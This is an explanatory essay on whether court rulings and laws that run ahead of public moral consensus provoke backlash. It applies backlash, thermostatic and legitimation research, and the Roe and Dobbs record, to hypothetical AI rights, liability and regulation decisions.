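# Public backlash when AI governance moves ahead of moral consensus

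## What counts as backlash, and when is a decision ahead of moral consensus?

Backlash is an adverse reaction to a decision that threatens the status quo. Lawyers and political scientists in the United States have argued about it for decades, mostly over court rulings on racial segregation, abortion and same-sex marriage. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem because the public has no settled moral view on questions that courts, legislatures and regulators will have to decide: whether AI systems can hold rights, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and what the law may forbid people to build or use.

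In a hypothetical case, a state's highest court rules that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may own the money it earns. Many residents think the idea is absurd. Candidates for the legislature campaign against the judges, win, and pass a bill that overturns the ruling. Because they promised to repeal all "the AI laws", the bill also ends a requirement that developers report dangerous failures, though hardly anyone had objected to it.

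How seriously to take this story depends on whether the ruling changes people's minds. The backlash could instead come entirely from a few well-funded groups that disliked AI rights from the start, without anyone changing their mind.

### What the word covers

In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) observed that scholars and journalists use "backlash" both for a shift of opinion against a group and for a reaction by people who had opposed the group all along. They blamed this ambiguity for much of the confusion over gay rights. In an earlier paper, *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, they had reserved the term for a "large, negative, and enduring" change in public opinion that is directed at a policy or a group and triggered by a challenge to the status quo. This is now usually called mass opinion backlash.

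To count as backlash, a shift must be large, negative and enduring. A fall of two points, which is within the error of most polls, is not large. A fall in support for something the court did not touch is not a negative shift against the policy or group in question. A slump that has gone by the following year is not enduring. The definition sets no threshold in points or months, so researchers have to pick their own. It also includes a causal claim, which is often the hardest part to establish. As Alex Kustov notes in Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer on public backlash, anyone who alleges backlash is guessing at what would have happened without the event. If support for AI ownership was already falling by three points a year, another three-point fall in the year after the ruling is not evidence that the ruling caused backlash. Kustov adds that the reaction must threaten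 to damage the cause that provoked it. This condition suits AI, because the fear is more about losing laws than about hostile opinion itself.

Countermobilisation occurs when people who already opposed a decision organise against it, for example through lawsuits, ballot measures, campaign spending or new bills. It is elite-led mobilisation when leaders and organisations start it without being prompted by a change in public opinion. Bishin and colleagues use "elite" broadly, to include national funders, heads of advocacy groups, state-level strategists, and local figures such as pastors and activist churchgoers.

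Polarisation and a loss of institutional trust are easy to confuse with these reactions. In polarisation, groups' views move apart, though the average view may not change. In a loss of institutional trust, people turn against the court or agency but keep the same view of the underlying question. Suppose that before the hypothetical ruling, 40% of residents favoured letting AI agents own money, 45% were against and 15% had no view. Two years later, the evidence would look different for each reaction.

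| Reaction | Polls | Elections | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass opinion backlash | Support has dropped to 25%, with falls in most groups | Candidates who defend the ruling lose former supporters | Legislators from both parties vote to reverse the ruling |
| Countermobilisation | Support is still 40% | A few donors fund a campaign against the judges, and existing opponents turn out in larger numbers | One advocacy group drafts the same hostile bill for ten states |
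| Polarisation | Support is still 40% overall, but has gone from 45% to 60% in one party and from 35% to 20% in the other | The ruling becomes a party issue, and few voters switch sides | Some states copy the ruling while others ban what it allows |
| Loss of trust in the court | Support is still 40%, but confidence in the court has dropped from 60% to 45% | Voters remove judges, whatever their view of AI | The legislature narrows the court's powers |

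Real reactions mix these four situations, and statutes are the weakest evidence of which one is under way, because a legislature might pass the same repeal in any of them. Kustov's example of genuine backlash is the wave of bills supporting fertility treatment that followed the Alabama Supreme Court's decision to grant legal personhood to frozen embryos. The political reaction was strong, but people may have supported fertility treatment all along, in which case the ruling changed what legislators did without changing public opinion. Polls from before and well after the ruling would be needed to show that the case passes the three tests.

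Donations are a better clue to whether a backlash comes from the public or from elites. Bishin and colleagues reasoned that an angry public would send many small donations, mostly from inside the state where the ruling applies, while an elite-led campaign would rely on a few large ones, often from national organisations based elsewhere.

Countermobilisation can still be as dangerous as a shift in public opinion. Bishin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be highly consequential, and in the invented case the reporting rule disappears whether or not any voters changed their minds.

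A decision can also provoke a milder reaction than backlash, or gain support. In a thermostatic response, people want less of a policy once government has supplied more of it. Kustov suggests that many supposed backlashes may be extreme cases of this ordinary adjustment. In legitimation, people move towards a decision because an authority they respect has made it. A ruling may also change the perceived norm, meaning what people believe most others think or do, without changing private opinion.

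### Three ways to be ahead of consensus

A moral consensus is broad agreement in a society on whether something is right, wrong or permissible. Majority support in a poll is not enough to show consensus, partly because it doesn't measure how much people care. The Harvard law professor Michael Klarman gives an example in the Los Angeles Times article *A gay marriage backlash?* (2013). When the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, most white Northerners agreed with the ruling, but only 5% of them thought civil rights was the country's most pressing issue. Among white Southerners, who overwhelmingly disagreed with the ruling, 40% thought so.

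A decision may be ahead of consensus because a majority opposes it. For example, Americans opposed same-sex marriage by roughly two to one when a Massachusetts court allowed it in 2003. Klarman argues that, in general, only rulings against public opinion tend to provoke backlash. But he concedes that *Brown* and the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* both met massive resistance even though the country was almost evenly split over each.

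A decision can also be ahead of moral consensus because most people have no formed view. They may never have considered the question, or they may give an interviewer an answer that might change within a month. This is often true of questions about AI, though not all of them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults about AI in February 2026. It found that 48% had heard or read only "a little" about AI, and 51% did not use chatbots. When asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, the systems that a ruling on AI property or AI liability would most likely concern.

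Yet the same people did hold opinions about AI. In Pew's survey, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans in June and July thought government had done too little to regulate it, and only 1% were unsure. More people are unsure when the question is specific. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of respondents could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and the share was 42% among those who had not used AI in the past month. Some of that contrast may come from how each question presented the "not sure" option. Still, knowing that people generally want more regulation gives a legislature very little information about which regulation they would accept.

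Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 of the same people twice, about four months apart, which gives a rough measure of how settled their answers were. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for new data centres in the respondent's own area. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. These correlations alone would be weak evidence of unformed opinion, because even how often people said they used AI, which is a behaviour, correlated at only 0.66. But opposition to the local data centres also rose from 49% to 61% between the interviews, which is harder to attribute to noise in survey answers.

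There is less polling on AI rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers a September 2025 survey of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38% favoured limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 34% favoured none regardless of the system's abilities, 8% expected rights similar to those of humans, and 20% were unsure. Because the survey included only people who had used AI in this way, its results are unlikely to represent the country.

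Bishin and colleagues doubt that mass opinion backlash happens much, partly on the ground that people go to great lengths to keep opinions once they have formed them. That reason is weaker when people have not yet formed an opinion. The first thing many people hear about AI ownership may be the ruling itself or a politician's attack on it, and either could shape a view that later proves hard to change. Unformed opinion therefore leaves room for both backlash and legitimation, and findings about gay rights or abortion apply to such issues only with care.

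### The decisions, and who makes them

AI decisions fall into three kinds, and the costs land on different people.

- **Rights.** Can an AI system have legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which humans and corporations have in different forms? The cost of a yes falls on owners, who lose some control, and on people who believe that only human beings should have such standing.
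- **Liability.** Who pays when an AI system does harm? The cost falls on the developer, on the business that used the system, or on the injured person, according to the answer.
- **Restrictions.** What may people not build or use? The cost falls on companies that lose a market and on users who lose a tool, sometimes one they already rely on.

A decision to withhold rights from AI systems also counts as a decision on rights. In the United States, this typically takes the form of an exclusion bill, a state bill that bars AI systems from legal personhood, declares them not conscious, or both.

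Which body makes the decision also matters, because it determines how opponents can undo it. A court rules on disputes brought to it and has limited freedom to postpone them. The legislature can rewrite an ordinary law after a court interprets it, but undoing a court's interpretation of a constitution requires an amendment or different judges. Elected legislators can bargain over the terms of a statute, and a later majority can repeal it. Agency officials make rules under powers granted by statute, in the United States usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. The next administration can start rewriting a rule, a court can strike it down, and the legislature can take away the agency's power. In a federal country, a higher level of government can also displace state or local law, which is called pre-emption, so one act of Congress could set aside many states' AI rules at once.

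A rule's durability is separate from its popularity when it was introduced. A rule is durable to the extent that it remains in effect, enforced and undiluted, after the government that made it has changed. Durability depends largely on policy feedback, which is the effect a law has, once in force, on who supports it, who opposes it and how hard it is to repeal. For example, a reporting rule that has led companies to hire compliance staff has gained defenders it did not have at the start, though it may also have gained opponents.

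### The backlash thesis and its critics

The classic backlash thesis holds that courts which get ahead of the public harm the people they mean to help. Its best-known proponents are Klarman and the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. *Same-Sex Marriage and Backlash* (Siegel, 2016) sets out Klarman's three mechanisms: a ruling draws attention to an issue, angers people who see outside interference or activist judges, and forces changes in a different order from the one in which society would have accepted them. Such rulings, in Klarman's words, "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause they purport to advance". Rosenberg argues that courts can consolidate a social change that is well under way but cannot begin one. In *Saul Alinsky and the Litigation Campaign*, Rosenberg (2009) concluded that lawsuits had set back marriage equality "for at least a generation". Keck (2009)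 points out in *Beyond Backlash* that the two differ on *Brown*, which Rosenberg has generally treated as inconsequential and Klarman as counterproductive.

The main challenge comes from Bishin and colleagues, who deny that the public turns against a ruling at all. They argue that the apparent popular revolt is largely the work of existing organised opponents, who use a ruling to raise money and rally sympathisers. In *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues call mass opinion backlash a myth. Keck accepts that rulings provoke countermobilisation, but argues that this is neither their only effect nor their most prominent one, since court victories also raise supporters' hopes and turn radical proposals into moderate compromises. Siegel, a law professor at Yale, adds that the fight over the courts can help change public opinion, so opinion is not something fixed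 that judges must wait for.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that organised opposition follows contested rulings. They disagree about whether ordinary people change their minds, and about whether the cause ends up worse off than it would have been without the ruling. Siegel also notes that people who warn of backlash shift between claiming that courts cannot protect minorities, that they should not try, and that they should wait. For AI, the advice to wait is the most tempting. But in liability cases, at least, a court that waits for the public to make up its mind before deciding who pays for an injury leaves the injured person to cover the costs in the meantime.

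## Does public opinion move against a decision, and for how long?

Political scientists have two theories of how the public responds to government decisions. The thermostatic model predicts that opinion will move away from a decision, while legitimation theory predicts that opinion will move towards it. Half a century of American data suggests that both are partly right about the Supreme Court. On average, opinion moves slightly against the Court's prominent rulings for two or three years, then slightly towards them. Opinion also moves against major laws, but that movement doesn't reverse.

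### How the thermostat works

The thermostatic model comes from Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, a study of American attitudes to federal spending. Pollsters rarely ask people how much the government should spend. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount, and the answer depends on two quantities:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public would like, and P is the level it has. The relative preference, R, is the gap between them, which most polls measure. Because ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP, demand for more policy can fall either because people's ideal has fallen or because government has done more.

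Suppose AI law could be scored for strictness from 0 to 10. The median resident wants a 7 and the law is at 2, so R, the difference, is 5, and many people tell pollsters they want more regulation. The legislature then passes a law that raises strictness to 6. R drops to 1, and far fewer people ask for more regulation, although nobody's ideal has changed. If the legislature had gone to 8 instead, R would be −1 and the median resident would want some of the law taken back. With the law at 6, the public has got most of what it wanted, though a newspaper might report either result as a backlash.

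Wlezien tested the idea on federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for spending in each area as the percentage of people who said the government spent too little minus the percentage who said it spent too much. When defence appropriations grew by 1% in real terms, net support for defence spending fell by 2.7 points, controlling for Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union (a stand-in for P*). The response to total social spending was much weaker, at 0.18 points. Except for welfare, a change in one social programme's budget had no reliable effect on demand for that programme. Wlezien attributed this to the news carrying less information about individual social programmes than about defence. The model was meant only for areas where policy is "clearly defined and salient to the public".

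The public's preferred level of policy, P*, can also change. In *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, Wlezien and Soroka (2019) observed that American welfare spending had risen while demand for more stayed fairly flat. If P* had been fixed, demand should have fallen as spending rose, so something else must have been pushing it up. They traced this to the economy.

### Why a court might be different

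Legitimation theory starts from a suggestion that the political scientist Robert Dahl made in 1957. As Ura (2014) recounts in *Backlash and Legitimation*, Dahl thought that the Supreme Court had a "unique legitimacy" as interpreter of the Constitution, and that its approval could pass some of that legitimacy on to a policy. Later scholars also pointed to the black robes, the image of blind justice and other symbols of fair procedure. According to the theory, people with strong views can set all of this aside and keep disagreeing with a ruling, but some people with weaker views change sides.

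Dahl was writing about policies that the governing coalition already supported. The claim that the Court can win people over to a decision ahead of moral consensus goes further, and the evidence for it was mixed when Ura reviewed it. National polls taken shortly before and after famous rulings showed no consistent movement towards the Court's position. Laboratory experiments, and surveys in the communities where cases began, sometimes did. People were more likely to move when they had heard enough about the ruling and had no strong opinion beforehand, for instance on property rights or police searches.

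### Ura's test of both theories

Ura put the two theories into a single statistical model of public mood, an annual index that combines several dozen long-running poll series into one score for how liberal Americans want policy to be. The model used 54 annual scores, from 1956 to 2009. To measure the Court's decisions, Ura counted those that made the front page of the *New York Times*, subtracted the conservative ones from the liberal ones in each year, and kept a running total of how far each year's difference was above or below the average. Ura kept a similar running total for important laws passed by Congress, and also controlled for inflation and unemployment.

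To separate immediate effects from delayed ones, Ura used an error-correction model. With a single cause, it looks like this:

ΔYₜ = α₀ + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₁ΔXₜ + β₂Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

- **ΔYₜ** is the change in mood between last year and this year.
- **α₀** is a constant.
- **Yₜ₋₁** is last year's mood, and **α₁** gives the speed at which mood returns to its equilibrium. Ura's estimate was −0.28, so 28% of any gap closes each year.
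- **ΔXₜ** is this year's change in the running total of liberal rulings, and **β₁** is its immediate effect, −0.09 points of mood per ruling.
- **Xₜ₋₁** is last year's running total, and **β₂**, estimated at 0.02, is the portion of the long-run effect that arrives in the first year after a ruling.
- **εₜ** is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

The long-run effect is β₂ divided by −α₁. Ura reports it as +0.09, but the printed coefficients give 0.02 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.07. Rounding can explain the difference, since a β₂ of 0.024 would be printed as 0.02 and give an effect of 0.086.

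If the Court issues one more prominent liberal ruling than it otherwise would have, mood drops by 0.09 that year, which leaves it 0.18 below the level it will eventually reach. The next year, 28% of that distance closes, or 0.05, leaving mood 0.04 below where it started. After k years the effect is 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72ᵏ. The table compares this path with the one for an important liberal law, whose long-run effect Ura put at −0.26. It shows the law's immediate effect as zero because Ura could not distinguish the estimate (+0.07) from zero.

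| Years since the decision | Effect of one more liberal ruling on mood | Effect of one more important liberal law on mood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.090 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.040 | −0.073 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.023 | −0.163 |
| 4 | +0.042 | −0.190 |
| Long run | +0.09 | −0.26 |

The ruling's effect changes sign a little over two years after the decision, or after about two and a half years if the long-run figure is 0.07. A conservative ruling follows the same path with the signs reversed, because the model is built on the assumption that liberal and conservative rulings work alike.

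Mood is largely a relative preference, R. In Wlezien's equation, a liberal law raises P, which lowers R even if everyone is content with the law, so the last column doesn't show that people turn against liberal laws. The Court result is more surprising. A liberal ruling also raises P, so if R still ends up higher than before, P* must have risen by more than P did. Ura therefore interprets the long-run movement as a real change in what people want.

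The difference in the first year probably means less. The justices deliberate in secret, so the public reacts to a sudden announcement. They also usually finish their term by June, which leaves half a year for the reaction to appear in that year's figures. Congress works in the open, so people may have reacted to a bill long before it becomes law.

An older set of polls shows a similar reversal. The political scientist Thomas Marshall compared 18 pairs of polls, each pair asking about an issue before and after the Court ruled on it. The time between the ruling and the second poll varied widely. On Ura's reading of Marshall's figures, opinion starts 7.4 points further from the Court's position and then moves 2.2 points towards it each year, so the gap closes after about 3.4 years (7.4 ÷ 2.2). Marshall later added 28 more comparisons, and across all 46, as Ura noted in a summary for the London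 School of Economics, shifts away from the Court were as common as shifts towards it. That balance could arise because some polls caught the dip and others the recovery, or because rulings had no effect. The 18 pairs are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since the polls with long gaps concerned different rulings from the polls with short ones.

### How much weight the result can bear

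The initial dip that Ura calls a backlash does not meet the definition of mass opinion backlash, which requires a large and enduring shift. Mood typically varies by a little over four points around its average, and one ruling moves it by about 2% of that spread. A typical year has about five more rulings in one direction than the other, which together move mood by only half a point. These figures are averages over all front-page cases, with each case counted equally, so a single extraordinary ruling could have a much larger effect without showing up in the estimate.

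A more serious limitation for forecasting the reaction to a particular decision is that mood measures the general appetite for liberal policy. After a ruling that AI agents may own money, people could turn sharply against letting them do so while still wanting as much health spending as before, and the index would hardly change. Marshall's polls covered the specific issues, so they are more relevant here, although there are few of them.

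The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the Court's rulings partly follow public mood. Ura checked this by isolating the part of the Court's output that could be predicted from economic growth and from newspapers' judgments, when the justices were nominated, of how liberal they were. The estimated effects were somewhat larger. When Ura instead used rulings that had not made the front page, neither the short-run nor the long-run effect differed reliably from zero, so a decision may need publicity to move opinion in either direction.

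Statisticians have argued about the method. Grant and Lebo (2017), in *Error Correction Methods with Political Time Series*, argue that political scientists have misunderstood essential points about error-correction models and that these models often detect relationships that don't exist. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Don't jettison the general error correction model just yet*, accept part of the criticism but hold that careful use avoids most false findings. The criticism is a reason for some caution about Ura's result. Because a running total changes slowly, 54 years can include only a few large swings, and any of them might have coincided with a swing in mood for some other reason.

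The data also end in 2009, well before the Court's standing fell around the time of its 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. In a podcast interview with Grossmann (2023), *Will Supreme Court opinions provoke public backlash?*, Ura said that a related model of public approval of the Court had fitted the facts less well since 2021. Ura still expected backlash and then acceptance, but admitted that "my gut and my political science say different things".

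The doubt came from Ura's guess about why backlash fades. For decades after the Second World War, politicians who disliked a ruling usually told their supporters that they would have to live with it, and their supporters accepted this. Abortion was the main exception. If this is right, the recovery in the table depends less on the authority of judges and the Constitution than on whether political leaders accept defeat. Countermobilisation could then prevent legitimation without changing anyone's mind, because people who would have come to accept the ruling never hear that the argument is over.

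### Later tests of the two models

The main challenge to the thermostat since 2021 is that people may not know enough about policy to respond to it. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) doubt that a mostly inattentive public follows policy in dozens of areas. They propose that people instead infer policy from which party holds the White House. Their example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. Its central requirement that individuals buy insurance came from a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one that a Republican governor had introduced in Massachusetts. The public still saw the law as liberal because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats passed it.

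This shortcut works only if the parties regularly take opposite sides. On questions where they mostly agree, such as NASA funding, Atkinson and colleagues find that opinion doesn't respond to a change of president. On a third group of issues, which includes racial equality, women's equality and gay rights, opinion has moved in one direction for decades, as people adopted new views and younger generations replaced older ones. This trend has outweighed any short-term reaction to government.

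Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who developed the thermostatic model together, maintain that the public does notice real policy changes. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, they report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that less-informed people respond too. Researchers have also applied the model outside the United States and to issues other than budgets. *Public opinion and immigration policy across Western Europe (1980–2017)* describes an "immigration thermostat" in 13 countries, where public demand responded to changes in immigration policy.

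The most recent American test suggests that both camps are partly right. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) tracked attitudes to spending on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Net support for more spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents, regardless of how much was being spent. It also fell as total social spending rose, and controlling for the president's party barely weakened that effect. But people were mostly responding to the total across all four areas. Spending within an area had no reliable effect of its own in the combined analysis, and for education the researchers found no reliable response at all. Even on a familiar subject with four decades of steady polling, public opinion responds only loosely to policy, and in some areas it may not respond.

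Fontana and Krewson (2022) also tested legitimation more closely in *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*, surveying American adults in February 2020. They told 281 of them that the Supreme Court had just upheld the use of race as one factor in university admissions, and told 285 others nothing. Those who learned of the ruling were more likely to think the policy constitutional and to favour it. But only Democrats' views of the policy shifted, and most of them already leaned that way. Republicans' views of the policy didn't change, but they became more inclined to see the Court as political and out of touch.

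The immediate effect in the experiment was positive on average, whereas Ura's was negative. One possible reason is that the participants answered right after reading two neutral sentences about the ruling, before anyone had encouraged them to be angry about it.

### What this means for an AI statute and an AI ruling

Suppose Congress requires developers to test powerful AI models before releasing them. Under the thermostatic model, the share of Americans who think government has done too little about AI (68% in the Annenberg survey) should fall as news of the law spreads. That fall could reflect satisfaction or regret, and pollsters could tell which only by also asking whether people want to keep the law. They would need to start asking well before the final vote, because some of the reaction will come while the bill is still in Congress.

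Support for more AI regulation might not fall at all. A testing requirement is much harder to follow than a defence budget, and people who never hear of it cannot react to it. If they judge by the president's party, support could fall under a Democrat who signs no AI law and rise under a Republican who signs several. Van Hauwaert and colleagues' result also raises the possibility that people would respond to how much government seems to be regulating overall, of which AI would be a small part.

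If the Supreme Court held that AI agents may own what they earn, Ura's averages imply a dip, a return to the starting point in the third year and a slight gain after that. Most members of state lower houses face election every two years, so opponents would have at least one election, and perhaps a chance to pass hostile laws, during the dip. A dip of Ura's size would have almost no effect on that election, but one of Marshall's size, 7 points on the issue itself, could matter a good deal. Neither study covers state courts, where an early AI case might well end, and state courts probably don't have as much authority with the public.

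Ura's index classifies every case as liberal or conservative, and it is not clear which such a ruling would be. Granting property to a new kind of owner looks like an extension of rights, usually a liberal cause, but the ruling might also help a company keep its profits from the people its software had harmed. Until the parties take sides, many people would have no obvious way to classify it.

The thermostatic model treats P* as more or less fixed in the short run, but many people may have no P* on AI ownership until the ruling leads them to form one. ΔP* could then be larger than ΔP and could have either sign, so the model can't predict whether demand for AI rights would rise or fall. There is also no evidence yet that AI rights would follow the decades-long trend that Atkinson and colleagues describe for equality between human groups.

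Legitimation theory applies rather better to unformed opinion, since the people courts persuaded in experiments mostly lacked firm views. A court would therefore be more likely to persuade people if it ruled early, before they had made up their minds, provided that politicians let the ruling stand. If one party's leaders attacked the ruling, the findings of the admissions experiment would apply better, and the Court would gain support for AI ownership among people already inclined to accept it but lose the respect of the rest.

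## Did Roe v. Wade cause the conflict over abortion, and what did its reversal do?

Ura described American politicians' habit of telling their supporters to live with Supreme Court rulings they disliked. Abortion was the main exception. In January 1973, in *Roe v. Wade*, the Court struck down a Texas law that banned abortion except to save the woman's life. It held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion until the fetus is viable, meaning able to live outside the womb. Opponents campaigned against that right for 49 years, until the Court ended it in June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The two rulings are useful to compare because the same court first granted a right and then withdrew it.

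### The case against Roe

According to the court-centred account, the states were working out their own compromises on abortion when the Court took the decision away from them, and the losers turned their anger on the Court and on politics in general. In *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, Greenhouse and Siegel (2011) collect examples of this view and then dispute it. The columnist David Brooks wrote that the justices had "set off a cycle of political viciousness and counter-viciousness". Some supporters of abortion rights agree. In *Roe Rage* (2007), Post and Siegel describe progressives who fear going to court because they believe Roe gave rise to the New Right, the conservative movement that later helped elect Ronald Reagan.

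Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a more careful criticism in 1992, the year before she joined the Supreme Court. She agreed that the Texas law was unconstitutional but thought the Court had gone too far too fast. She argued that a ruling that struck down that law and stopped there "might have served to reduce rather than to fuel controversy". On this view, the mistake was ruling too broadly, and a court could avoid it and still take the case.

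*Fueling Controversy* (Beck, 2011) uses the justices' private papers to show how the ruling broadened. Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, at first planned to strike down the Texas law as too vague, without deciding how far into pregnancy any right to abortion would last. In November 1972 he circulated a draft that protected abortion until the end of the first trimester, about 12 weeks, and admitted in a covering memo that the line was "arbitrary". By late December he had moved it to viability, which the justices then put at about 28 weeks. Neither side had argued about where the line should fall, and the Court did not need to draw one to decide the case, since the Texas ban applied from the start of pregnancy.

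Beck argues that this choice made a lasting settlement almost impossible. Legislatures could no longer pass the sort of compromise other countries had reached. Supporters of abortion rights had to defend second-trimester procedures, which were easy to describe in gruesome terms. And the law no longer matched the view of large majorities that second-trimester abortions should generally be illegal.

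### The conflict before the ruling

Greenhouse and Siegel reply that the fight was well under way by 1973. Between 1967 and 1970, twelve states passed laws that allowed abortion in limited circumstances, such as rape or a danger to the woman's health. In 1970 four more (Alaska, Hawaii, New York and Washington) allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. The Catholic Church fought these bills state by state. In April 1967 the country's bishops also voted to spend $50,000 on a national campaign, and their staff used the money to begin organising the National Right to Life Committee.

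The opposition was an organised minority, but it halted a popular reform before the Supreme Court ruled. Reform bills failed in twelve states in 1971 and 1972. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to bring back its old ban, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Yet in a Gallup poll that summer, 64% of Americans, including 56% of Catholics, agreed that the decision to have an abortion should be left to a woman and her doctor.

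Republican strategists saw an opportunity in this. Catholics had traditionally voted Democratic, and before the 1972 election advisers urged President Nixon to win some of them over by attacking "abortion on demand". Nixon's supporters called his Democratic opponent, George McGovern, the "triple-A" candidate, for amnesty, abortion and acid. This message was at odds with the views of most Republican voters, 68% of whom agreed with Gallup's statement, compared with 59% of Democrats.

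Roe alone probably did not divide the parties, because the division appeared years later. Republicans in Congress began to vote against abortion at a higher rate than Democrats only in 1979, and Republican voters remained more supportive of abortion than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. Evangelical Protestants, who later became central to the anti-abortion movement, also did not react strongly at first. The Southern Baptist Convention had called in 1971 for laws permitting abortion in cases such as rape and severe fetal deformity, and some Southern newspapers welcomed the ruling. The preacher Jerry Falwell took up the issue only in the late 1970s, when Republican organisers were encouraging him to form the Moral Majority, a political movement of conservative Christians.

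Greenhouse and Siegel conclude that competition between the parties explains the timing better than the ruling does. The timing counts against Roe having been enough to cause the conflict on its own, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. Before 1973, opponents of abortion could win in a state legislature. Afterwards they had to change the Constitution or the Court, and either required a national party. Republican organisers in 1979 might have had much less use for the issue if the fifty state legislatures had still been deciding it.

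Beck accepts that Roe did not start the conflict, and Greenhouse and Siegel do not claim that the conflict before Roe caused the conflict after it. They mainly disagree about whether a narrower ruling would have led to a settlement. The failed bills of 1971 and 1972 suggest that legislatures were unwilling to compromise, but they are weak evidence of what legislatures would have done after the ruling that Ginsburg wanted, which would have struck down only the Texas law. That ruling would have put pressure on every state with a similar ban to write a new one, and legislators were under no such pressure in 1971.

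In *Bridging the Great Divide*, a response to Greenhouse and Siegel, Inniss agrees that Roe did not start the conflict but thinks their history leaves out race and class. The Republican plan to win over Catholics was part of a wider strategy of appealing to white resentment of black civil rights gains, among working-class Catholics in Northern cities as well as in the South. Some of Greenhouse and Siegel's evidence supports this. Paul Weyrich, one of the organisers who approached Falwell, later insisted that evangelicals had entered politics because the government threatened the tax exemption of segregated Christian schools, and that abortion had failed to interest them. The people who organised against Roe had several grievances, so it would have been hard to predict from the content of the ruling how large the opposition would become.

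### Whether Roe changed minds

There is little sign that public opinion turned against abortion after Roe. *Backlash to the Future?* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2013) reports that three major surveys taken soon after the ruling, by Harris, Field and the National Opinion Research Center, showed that the ruling had consolidated the broad support for abortion that existed in 1972.

In 1989 the political scientists Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki reported that average opinion on abortion barely moved after Roe, but the views of different social groups moved further apart.

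Later researchers have questioned whether studies of this kind can show that a ruling caused the change. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, cite Franklin and Kosaki as an example of the common method of comparing people who have heard of a ruling with people who have not, often months after it. The two may have differed before the ruling, since people who follow news about abortion probably care about it more. New laws and campaigning in the months after the ruling may also have affected their answers. Groups may well have moved apart in the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much the Court caused this.

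### Dobbs as the reverse test

*Dobbs* began as a dispute over a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks. The Court used the case to overrule *Roe* altogether, which left each state free to ban abortion. Most Americans supported legal abortion, so the Court moved ahead of moral consensus by taking away a right rather than granting one.

It also gave researchers a much better chance to measure the reaction. On 2 May 2022, Politico published a leaked draft of the opinion, which took the public by surprise. Clark and colleagues had just finished a national survey. They surveyed people again after the leak and after the final ruling in June, using both a panel of the same people (5,489 interviews in all) and a fresh cross-section of the public (10,107 interviews) in each round. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

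| What changed | Period | Same people | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for legal abortion | Leak to ruling | No reliable change | +2.6 |
| Belief that other Americans support legal abortion | Leak to ruling | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Belief that the Court should overturn Roe | Before to after the leak | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Legitimacy of the Court, among Democrats | Before the leak to ruling | −11.3 | −11.4 |
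| Legitimacy of the Court, among Republicans | Before the leak to ruling | +7.8 | +7.1 |

People's own support for legal abortion rose in the fresh samples but not in the panel. The panel is a better guide to whether individuals changed their minds, because the rise in the fresh samples could partly reflect who happened to answer each time. But people may drop out of a panel or start to guess what the researchers are looking for. Clark and colleagues check each against the other and conclude that the ruling had no meaningful effect on personal attitudes to abortion.

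That conclusion covers a short period. The researchers did not ask people for their own views on abortion until after the leak, so they could not detect any change the leak caused. This is a serious gap, because the leak was when most people learned that Roe was about to fall.

In both samples, people came to think that more of their fellow citizens supported legal abortion, even as the Court was ending the right to it. Clark and colleagues attribute this to coverage of the ruling. They found 21 polls on abortion from around that time, of which 20 showed strong support for abortion rights, and journalists reported only those 20. Right after the ruling, some 4 million Twitter posts engaged with such polls. The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had learned of the leak from social media did think public support was higher, but they also supported abortion more themselves, and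 probably had beforehand.

The Court did persuade some people on narrower points, as legitimation theory predicts. After the leak, more people said that the Court should overturn Roe, and Republicans accounted for the increase. The researchers also asked at which week a fetus becomes "viable, that is, a human life". After the ruling, the average answer fell by about a week, from just above the Mississippi law's 15-week limit to just below it. People seem to have followed the Court on the law and on the number of weeks while keeping their moral views.

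An experiment casts some doubt on whether the perceived norm changed. In *Can Dobbs Change Minds on Abortion?*, Fornaro surveyed 1,536 American adults after the ruling and had some of them first read an excerpt about it. The excerpt had no significant effect on their own views or on their beliefs about what others thought. Many participants must already have known about *Dobbs*, so the excerpt may only have reminded them of it, although Fornaro found that prior knowledge of the ruling made no difference to the result. The result is also compatible with Clark and colleagues' explanation, because if coverage of an angry public changed the perceived norm, a short text about the decision would not reproduce that change.

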